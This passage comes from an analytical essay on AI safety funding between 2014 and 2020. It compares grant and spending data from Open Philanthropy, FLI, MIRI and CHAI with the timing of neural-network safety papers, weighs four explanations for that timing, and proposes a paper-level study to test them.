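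McAleese also wrote that funding grew by about $13m a year on average, which is the slope of a straight line fitted to his totals for 2014 to 2022. The slope for 2014 to 2020 is $6.5m a year, so half of the higher figure comes from very large grants in 2021 and 2022.

### Later revisions

McAleese updated the post in January 2025, mainly to add data through 2024. He also added a category for other donors, in which the large amounts were cryptocurrency gifts made after 2020.

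*A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) gives Open Philanthropy's totals as $1.19m for 2015, $6.56m for 2016 and $43.2m for 2017. These match McAleese's figures, but this is weak confirmation because both compilations rely on the foundation's own records. The genealogy also helps explain why Timelines Wiki fell nearly $60m short of the total implied by Grilo's trend line. It puts Open Philanthropy's 2021 grants at $81.7m, while Timelines Wiki lists only about $30m for that year. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from 2021, and the wiki's totals for earlier years are more complete than they seemed.

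A more thorough revision could use Trace, a database of donations that the funding platform Manifund had assembled by August 2026. It combines more than 20 sources, including funders' websites, Jaan Tallinn's own list of donations and the tax filings of American charities. Trace could fill some of the gaps left by private donors, but software assigned most of the labels for each donation's purpose, and some totals are guesses about funders that do not report their grants. Some of its records come from the Donations List Website, whose creator asked Manifund to warn users that nobody had fully checked them.

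These sums are small compared with what the funders now give. Manifund lists $409m in donations from Open Philanthropy for 2025 alone, almost three times McAleese's total for all the main funders from 2015 to 2020.

### Growth over the whole period and in single years

Every source that covers several years shows strong growth. The simplest evidence is MIRI's spending, which rose from $0.95m in 2014 to $7.5m in 2020. In 2020 MIRI alone spent over four times Farquhar's estimate for the whole field in 2014, and more than his estimate for the field in 2016. Better record-keeping cannot explain this growth, because the comparisons are between MIRI's own spending in different years and between MIRI and field totals that already included it. Inflation cannot explain it either, since prices rose by only 11% over the six years at the 1.75% annual rate that Grilo used.

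Grants also grew, even without the largest ones. McAleese's totals are $51m for 2015 to 2017 and $88m for 2018 to 2020, an increase of 72%. Without the grant to OpenAI in the first period and the one to CSET in the second, the totals are $21m and $33m, an increase of 56%.

The sources disagree much more about single years:

| Change from the year before | Organisations' spending | McAleese's grants by award date | Open Philanthropy's grants spread over their terms |
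|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | +100% (Farquhar) | +453% | About +25% |
| 2017 | +9% (MIRI) | +558% | About +1,000% |
| 2018 | +97% (MIRI) | −90% | −18% |
| 2019 | +66% (six organisations) | +1,391% | +99% |
| 2020 | +7% (six organisations) | −69% | −18% |

All three columns rise in 2016, 2017 and 2019, though by very different amounts. In 2018 and 2020 they do not all move in the same direction. The spending column is the most relevant to how much research an organisation could pay for, but it covers only MIRI in 2017 and 2018, and MIRI was not typical. GCRI's spending, for example, grew by only a fifth in 2018.

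The 66% rise in 2019 is better supported, since spending grew at all six organisations that year. It may be too low, because the 2018 figure for the Center on Long-Term Risk covers the whole foundation it belonged to. The direction of change in 2020 depends on whether MIRI is included, as the other five organisations' combined spending fell by 12%.

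## Did the money come before the neural-network safety papers?

Spending on AI safety grew severalfold between 2014 and 2020, and neural-network safety papers went from rare to common. No published yearly count of those papers begins before the first large grants, so output can't be compared with spending year by year. The evidence comes from the dates of particular grants and papers, the employers and funders that authors named, and the later work of people and centres that received money.

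### Four accounts

On one account, grants supported people who later wrote the papers, though a grant need not have been directly connected to a paper. The field was tiny in 2015, and a small award could keep someone working on safety until a company hired them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reported the experiments in which people compared pairs of video clips. Paul Christiano had held an FLI grant at Berkeley before he joined OpenAI, and Jan Leike had worked at FHI before he joined DeepMind. The account looks even stronger if it includes the donations that OpenAI used to pay its first researchers. One of the donors was Elon Musk, who also paid for most of FLI's grant competition.

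A second account is that company researchers led and grants followed. In explaining its $30m grant to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that OpenAI had first approached it about funding safety research, and that the foundation had then proposed a much broader partnership. Christiano and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, were already the foundation's technical advisers. They also shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. The foundation thought that leading AI companies would probably be essential for creating places to do technical safety work. If so, it was backing a change that company researchers had begun.

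The third account is that progress in deep learning drove both the funding and the papers. In 2014 safety researchers had few impressive learning systems to experiment on, but by 2016 programs had taught themselves to play video games and beaten a champion at Go. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) offered a version of this explanation, arguing that some safety problems arise mainly in complex agents acting in complex environments, which "may explain why these problems have received so little study in the past". The same progress attracted donors. Open Philanthropy justified its interest by calling AI one of the most dynamic and potentially world-changing areas of science. On this account, the field would have turned to neural networks at about the same time even without the grants.

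Finally, the pattern may partly result from how grants and papers are dated, because award dates usually come before any spending and publication dates come long after the work began. Suppose a laboratory starts an experiment in January 2017, a foundation hears about it and awards a grant in October, and a conference publishes the paper in July 2018. The records would show money in 2017 and a paper in 2018, even though the research began before the grant.

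The choice of dates can change whether the money or the papers appear to have come first, and by how long, but it cannot explain the whole shift. Sebastian Farquhar found no spending on deep reinforcement learning for safety in 2014, and by the middle of 2017 two companies had published a substantial experiment. The other three explanations could all be true together, so the evidence mostly helps show how much each contributed.

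### The order of events from 2015 to 2020

| Date | Money and staff | Papers and AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | FLI names 37 winning projects | – |
| August 2015 | Open Philanthropy awards $1.2m to FLI | – |
| June 2016 | – | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* |
| August 2016 | Open Philanthropy promises $5.6m to launch CHAI | – |
| Late 2016 | Several safety researchers join DeepMind | CHAI's "The Off-Switch Game" |
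| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy promises OpenAI $30m | – |
| June 2017 | – | *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* |
| October 2017 | Open Philanthropy promises MIRI $3.75m | – |
| November 2017 | – | DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy funds its first doctoral fellows | OpenAI's papers on debate and amplification |
| 2019 | CSET opens with $55m | OpenAI announces GPT-2, a language model |
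| 2020 | The Long-Term Future Fund turns further towards individuals | OpenAI announces GPT-3 and trains a model to summarise text from human feedback |

FLI's grants came almost a year before *Concrete Problems*, but all of Open Philanthropy's large grants came after it. By the end of 2017, the two companies had published an experiment with human feedback and a set of test environments, while the new academic centre was still hiring its first staff.

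Even the second row has a dating problem. *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*, published by Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, gives August 2015 as the award date of Open Philanthropy's contribution. FLI had named the winners whom the contribution helped to fund a month earlier, on 1 July, so award dates can evidently be late as well as early.

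### Who paid for the two best-known papers

| | *Concrete Problems*, June 2016 | Human preferences, June 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Google Brain | Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Dan Mané | – |
| OpenAI | John Schulman | Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei |
| DeepMind | – | Jan Leike, Miljan Martic, Shane Legg |
| Universities | Jacob Steinhardt (Stanford), Paul Christiano (Berkeley) | – |
| No employer given | – | Tom Brown |
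| Outside grants acknowledged | One FLI grant, to Christiano | None |

Four of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems* worked for companies. The only grant in the acknowledgements is Christiano's from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). It is presumably the $50,000 listed in FLI's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* for him to study systems that do what a human operator would have done if consulted. That is less than 1% of what FLI awarded in 2015. At Farquhar's rate of $300,000 a year, it would have paid for an industry researcher for two months. Christiano also did a minority of his work on the paper as a contractor, partly at OpenAI.

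The larger grants, to CHAI and OpenAI, could not have paid for "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" because they were awarded two and nine months after it came out. The paper also didn't need much money, since it proposes experiments but reports none. Some of its ideas were older than the first results from the FLI grants. Amodei and colleagues credit informal writing by Steinhardt and Christiano as an inspiration, including a series that Christiano had put online in 2015.

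The acknowledgements do show close contact with the main funder. In them, the researchers thank Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy, as well as Daniel Dewey, for discussions. According to Open Philanthropy, Dewey had helped FLI run its grant competition and later took charge of the foundation's own AI grants. Either side may have influenced the other, but the acknowledgements don't show which did.

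Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI could have helped fund the 2017 paper. The grant was worth $10m a year, so up to $2.5m could have reached OpenAI in the three months before the paper appeared. But by then Christiano and colleagues had tested their method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, paid contractors to compare clips, and repeated many of the experiments with parts of the method removed. That much work probably began before March. Half of the team worked at DeepMind, which Google supported, and OpenAI had other donors. The paper acknowledges support only from OpenAI and DeepMind.

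The grant may still have contributed to OpenAI's later work, including the debate and amplification papers of 2018. Money for general support is interchangeable with other income, and Karnofsky planned to use his seat on OpenAI's board to encourage alignment research. But OpenAI was already doing this kind of work when it asked for the money, so the grant cannot explain that earlier work.

Christiano and colleagues also reported what an experiment cost, which helps test the idea that the field did theory because it could not afford anything else. Training a network on one Atari game took about a day on a rented machine and cost about $25. The human comparisons took about five hours, or $36 of labour at the American minimum wage. A project would need many runs, including failed ones, but even a thousand runs at $25 would cost about as much as employing one industry researcher for a month.

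MIRI could have afforded that much computing in 2016. It would have had more trouble hiring people who could make the experiment work, because companies paid such people far more than MIRI paid its research fellows. If a lack of money held back this kind of experiment, the main obstacle was salaries, so it is more plausible that grants paid for people than for computers.

### CHAI after its launch

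CHAI is the clearest case of a grant that created something new. According to Open Philanthropy, Stuart Russell did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new funding. He already had about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from an American defence research agency and $1.5m over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, but he had committed or would soon commit most of it. The new grant was for five years (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016).

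Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI* dates two of the centre's first papers, "The Off-Switch Game" and "Should Robots be Obedient?", to November 2016 and May 2017, three and nine months after the launch. Both study simple mathematical models of a person and a robot, and neither depends on training a neural network. Russell and his Berkeley colleagues were already working on related questions, so the early papers reflect the founders' existing work more than anything the centre's money added.

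Recruitment took longer. According to Timelines, an assistant director arrived 14 months after the launch, and the first research scientist accepted a post after 19 months. When Open Philanthropy made the grant, it forecast a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2m a year and have a reasonably good reputation. By Larks's figures, CHAI spent $1.45m in 2018 and reached $2m only in 2019. Three papers give a rough idea of how its research developed.

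*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues, treats learning what a person wants as a game in which only the person knows the goal. It first appeared in June 2016, two months before CHAI opened, yet its acknowledgements list CHAI as a supporter, probably because a later version added the name. Matching papers to grants by their acknowledgements would therefore credit CHAI with work its founders did before it opened. The acknowledgements also list FLI, American defence funding and a government fellowship, so donors worried about AI paid for only part of the work.

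Two years later, *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) made the same game much easier to solve. In earlier methods, the number of possible actions to consider grew exponentially with the number of goals the person might have. The new method avoids that growth by using the fact that the person already knows the goal. The paper is technical safety research and appeared 22 months after the launch, but it is about planning, not neural networks.

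*Adversarial Policies* (2019), which Russell co-authored, is one of the neural-network safety papers. It describes attacks in which an opponent learns behaviour that makes a system trained by deep reinforcement learning fail. It came out 33 months after CHAI's launch. If the founding grant contributed to it, that lag was much longer than the three months before the centre's first paper.

CHAI's history is therefore stronger evidence that grants increased safety research than that they turned it towards neural networks. Open Philanthropy listed inferring goals from behaviour, human inconsistency and the properties of ideal value systems among the centre's likely subjects, and did not mention neural networks. CHAI worked with neural networks more later, when it had engineers and students with the right skills and the rest of AI research was also using them.

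### The first doctoral fellows

In 2018 Open Philanthropy chose seven doctoral students in machine learning from more than 180 applicants and promised them money for up to five years. It estimated the cost at $1.245m, or about $36,000 per student per year. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* gives a lower total of $1.135m and dates the award to May. The fellowship is a more direct test of whether the money came first than a grant to a whole laboratory, because anyone can look up what the seven students published.

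In December 2020, Larks checked the abstracts on the students' websites. More than half of the students seemed to have published nothing relevant to AI safety in 2019 or 2020, and only one had co-written a paper that Larks considered highly relevant. If grants reliably produced safety papers, one would expect more relevant work from students whom a funder had selected partly for their interest in the long-term effects of AI.

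But Open Philanthropy intended the fellowships for more than safety research. It gave the fellows "a broad mandate" to decide which research would be most valuable, and wanted them to form a community with regular gatherings. One fellow had built a poker program that beat leading professionals, and another studied how people learn language. Larks accepted that the breadth was apparently deliberate, but did not understand what the fellowships were for.

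The result also depends on what counts as safety. Three of the seven worked on closely related topics. Aditi Raghunathan studied how to make machine learning reliable under attack, Felix Berkenkamp studied how robots can learn without dangerous mistakes, and Ruth Fong studied what happens inside neural networks. Steinhardt, who had worked with Raghunathan, thought she would be at or near the top of Riedel and Deibel's citation rankings in most years if they counted all her safety-relevant work. The same fellowships could look like a poor investment by Larks's standard and a very good one by Steinhardt's.

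Raghunathan was already a second-year student working on reliability when she won the fellowship, so she might have written much the same papers on a university stipend. Steinhardt credited her with one of two early papers that opened up the verification of neural networks. Counting her papers as results of the grant would overstate its effect, and counting the poker researcher's papers as failures would misjudge its purpose. Larks had no comparison group, such as applicants who narrowly missed selection, and two and a half years is only half of a five-year award. The scan is therefore weak evidence about grants in general, but it does show that money listed under AI risk can pay for machine-learning research that few people would call safety.

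### More money and fewer papers at MIRI

MIRI's spending rose about fourfold from 2016 to 2020, while the research that Larks discussed as MIRI's own fell from eight papers to three forum posts. This suggests that more money did not lead directly to more papers, since MIRI would then have been among the most productive groups in the field.

MIRI kept most of its results private and was mainly interested in theory, which explains part of the contrast. But even with a larger budget and an announced turn to machine learning, it had not published many neural-network papers by 2020, so money alone was not enough to produce them.

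The grants did not push MIRI very hard towards experiments. Open Philanthropy made its first award to MIRI in 2016 despite "strong reservations" about the institute's research, which it was not convinced was as valuable as other approaches. It increased its support in 2017 without requiring MIRI to change subject. A funder that prefers neural-network research can still shift the balance of the field by favouring groups that already do it, even if no group changes what it does.

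Total spending and total papers might be related among the groups other than MIRI, but leaving MIRI out would remove the largest counterexample.

### What progress in deep learning can explain

In *AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (2020), José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues looked at how safety research follows changes in AI. They used software to trace the kinds of AI and the safety issues discussed in research papers and media articles from AITopics, an archive run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. They separated artefacts (kinds of system, such as agents or classifiers) from techniques (such as neural networks or planning). They found that papers on safety within a paradigm tend to peak after the paradigm itself.

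This pattern fits the third account well. If safety researchers usually study whatever other AI researchers have recently made popular, grants aren't needed to explain why neural-network safety papers increased after the deep-learning successes of the early 2010s. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also concluded that safety research did too little to anticipate future systems, as one would expect if it mostly follows other AI research.

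Their evidence has limits for this purpose. Larks pointed out that most of the safety papers concerned near-term problems. They therefore belong largely to the wider literature that donors did not fund. Media articles may also follow public excitement rather than research. Neural networks had not peaked by 2020, so their pattern has to be inferred from older paradigms that had already risen and fallen. The tendency for safety work to come second also does not show how long it takes to appear or whether grants speed it up.

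Christiano and colleagues could hardly have run their 2017 preferences experiment in 2012, however much money safety donors had given them. Researchers had been training systems from human ratings or comparisons since at least 2011, but some of the earlier work closest to the experiment dealt with robots that had only four degrees of freedom (independent ways to move) and assumed a simple formula for the reward. The 2017 experiment handled robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, and games that the network received only as images. To do so, it used two reinforcement-learning algorithms from 2015 and 2016, mostly with settings that others had already found to work, and software that Google and OpenAI had released by 2016.

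Other parts of the literature also seem to have grown for reasons outside the donor-funded field. Juric and colleagues counted papers by keyword over 20 years and found that interpretability contributed most to the growth of technical safety research. Their count included explainable AI, which tries to give users reasons for a program's decisions and has obvious commercial uses. *Whose Safety?* found that papers on robustness, defence, controlling what models can do and modelling threats rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025. It connects this rise with the spread of chat models, another case in which the subjects of safety research followed the systems that companies had built.

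Progress in deep learning explains why such papers became possible and interesting, but not who wrote them. Thousands of people used the same algorithms in 2017, but very few tried to solve problems they associated with catastrophe. Christiano and Leike did, and both had spent time at institutions or on grants supported by donors who were worried about AI. The third account therefore better explains the timing, and the first better explains why those researchers were ready.

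### Why yearly totals cannot give the lag

Even with a good yearly count of neural-network papers, shifting the spending series by one or two years to see which lag fits best would probably not show whether the money came first. The example of an invented field shows why.

| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, $ million | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Neural-network safety papers | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |

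Lags of zero, one and two years all fit the data exactly. With no lag, the number of papers is five times that year's spending in millions. With a one-year lag, it is five times the previous year's spending, plus 10. With a two-year lag, it is five times the spending of two years earlier, plus 20. For 2020, these formulas give 5 × 10 = 50, 5 × 8 + 10 = 50 and 5 × 6 + 20 = 50.

The series also fits the opposite explanation, that donors respond to papers. Each year's spending equals exactly one-fifth of the previous year's number of papers, plus 2. These formulas have different constants, but nobody can say which constant is right because nobody knows how many papers the field would have produced without the money.

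Real figures would be less regular, but that would not help much with only five data points. A two-year lag leaves only three pairs of years to compare. Any two series of three rising numbers have a correlation above 0.5, on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, even if they are unrelated. The best-fitting lag could easily depend on one conference accepting a few extra papers.

A sudden change would be more informative. If spending stayed at $2m for two years before jumping to $10m in 2018, and papers stayed at 10 before jumping to 50 in 2019, a one-year lag would fit much better than no lag. The grant records contain large jumps, but the biggest come from the awards to OpenAI and CSET, which mostly did not pay for neural-network safety research. Individual groups' spending rose more gradually.

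### Growth in machine learning as a whole

Any count of papers would also need to be adjusted for the growth of machine learning. Suppose a set of conferences publishes 1,000 papers in one year and 3,000 four years later, and the number on neural-network safety rises from 10 to 30. The share is still 1%, so whatever made the conferences grow could explain the whole increase. If the number had risen to 60 instead, the share would have doubled, and only that doubling would need an explanation specific to safety.

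The conference project that used a language model to classify papers found that the number of safety papers nearly tripled between 2019 and 2020, while the total number of accepted papers rose by 36%. Safety papers' share of the total therefore grew by a factor of 2.1, so growth in machine learning explains a noticeable part of the increase but not most of it.

A second adjustment is needed because neural networks were also replacing other methods throughout AI. If a field published 40 technical safety papers every year, and the share using neural networks rose from a quarter to three-quarters over four years, its neural-network safety papers would rise from 10 to 30 a year without any growth in safety research. Determining whether safety was unusual would require comparing that change with the change in other AI research. If neural networks spread through both at the same rate, the general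 shift to deep learning would explain the increase with little need for grants as a cause.

Dividing by all machine-learning papers could therefore still attribute too much of the growth to grants. A better denominator would be papers that use neural networks or, for some questions, only papers on deep reinforcement learning. The right choice depends on the safety papers under study, since research on robots that learn by trial and error grew at a different time from research on language models.

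### A better test

A more useful study would work with individual papers. It could start from the technical papers in Riedel and Deibel's bibliography and the 707 preprints that Kirchner and colleagues gathered from it and other lists. It would also need more robustness papers from ordinary university departments, which the bibliography tended to miss. For each paper, two readers would independently record:

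- whether the researchers trained, tested or analysed a neural network, and separately whether they ran an experiment;
- the month in which the first preprint appeared;
- the authors' employers and the funders that they acknowledged, in both the first version and the published one;
- whether any author had previously held a safety grant or worked at a donor-funded group.

Checking both versions would catch cases like the CHAI acknowledgement on a paper older than CHAI. The authors' histories matter because acknowledgements alone would miss Christiano's and Leike's earlier positions. At ten minutes per paper, two readers would need about 120 hours for 360 papers. Each account predicts something different:

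| Account | What the study should find if the account is largely right |
|---|---|
| Grants paid for people | Authors of early neural-network safety papers often held grants or donor-funded posts first, and published more such papers afterwards |
| Company researchers led | The earliest papers come mainly from companies, and papers with donor funding appear later on the same subjects |
| Deep learning drove both | Neural networks spread through safety research about as fast as through the rest of AI, with or without grants |
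| Dating created the pattern | The gap between money and papers shrinks or reverses when first preprints replace publication dates |

The study would still need a way to estimate what grant recipients would have done without the money. FLI's 2015 competition and the 2018 fellowships both rejected most of their applicants. If FLI and Open Philanthropy shared their rankings in confidence, someone could compare the last few winners with the applicants just below them, who should have been similar in ability and interests. If the winners went on to write many more neural-network safety papers, the grants were probably the reason. The groups would be small, though, and a strong applicant who lost might have found another funder.

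Some money, such as BERI's help and company budgets, would remain hard to track. First preprints also appear months after the research begins, so the researchers could ask a sample of authors when they started each project and whether they already expected a grant. Open Philanthropy and OpenAI, for instance, discussed the $30m before the award, and OpenAI could have made plans based on those talks.
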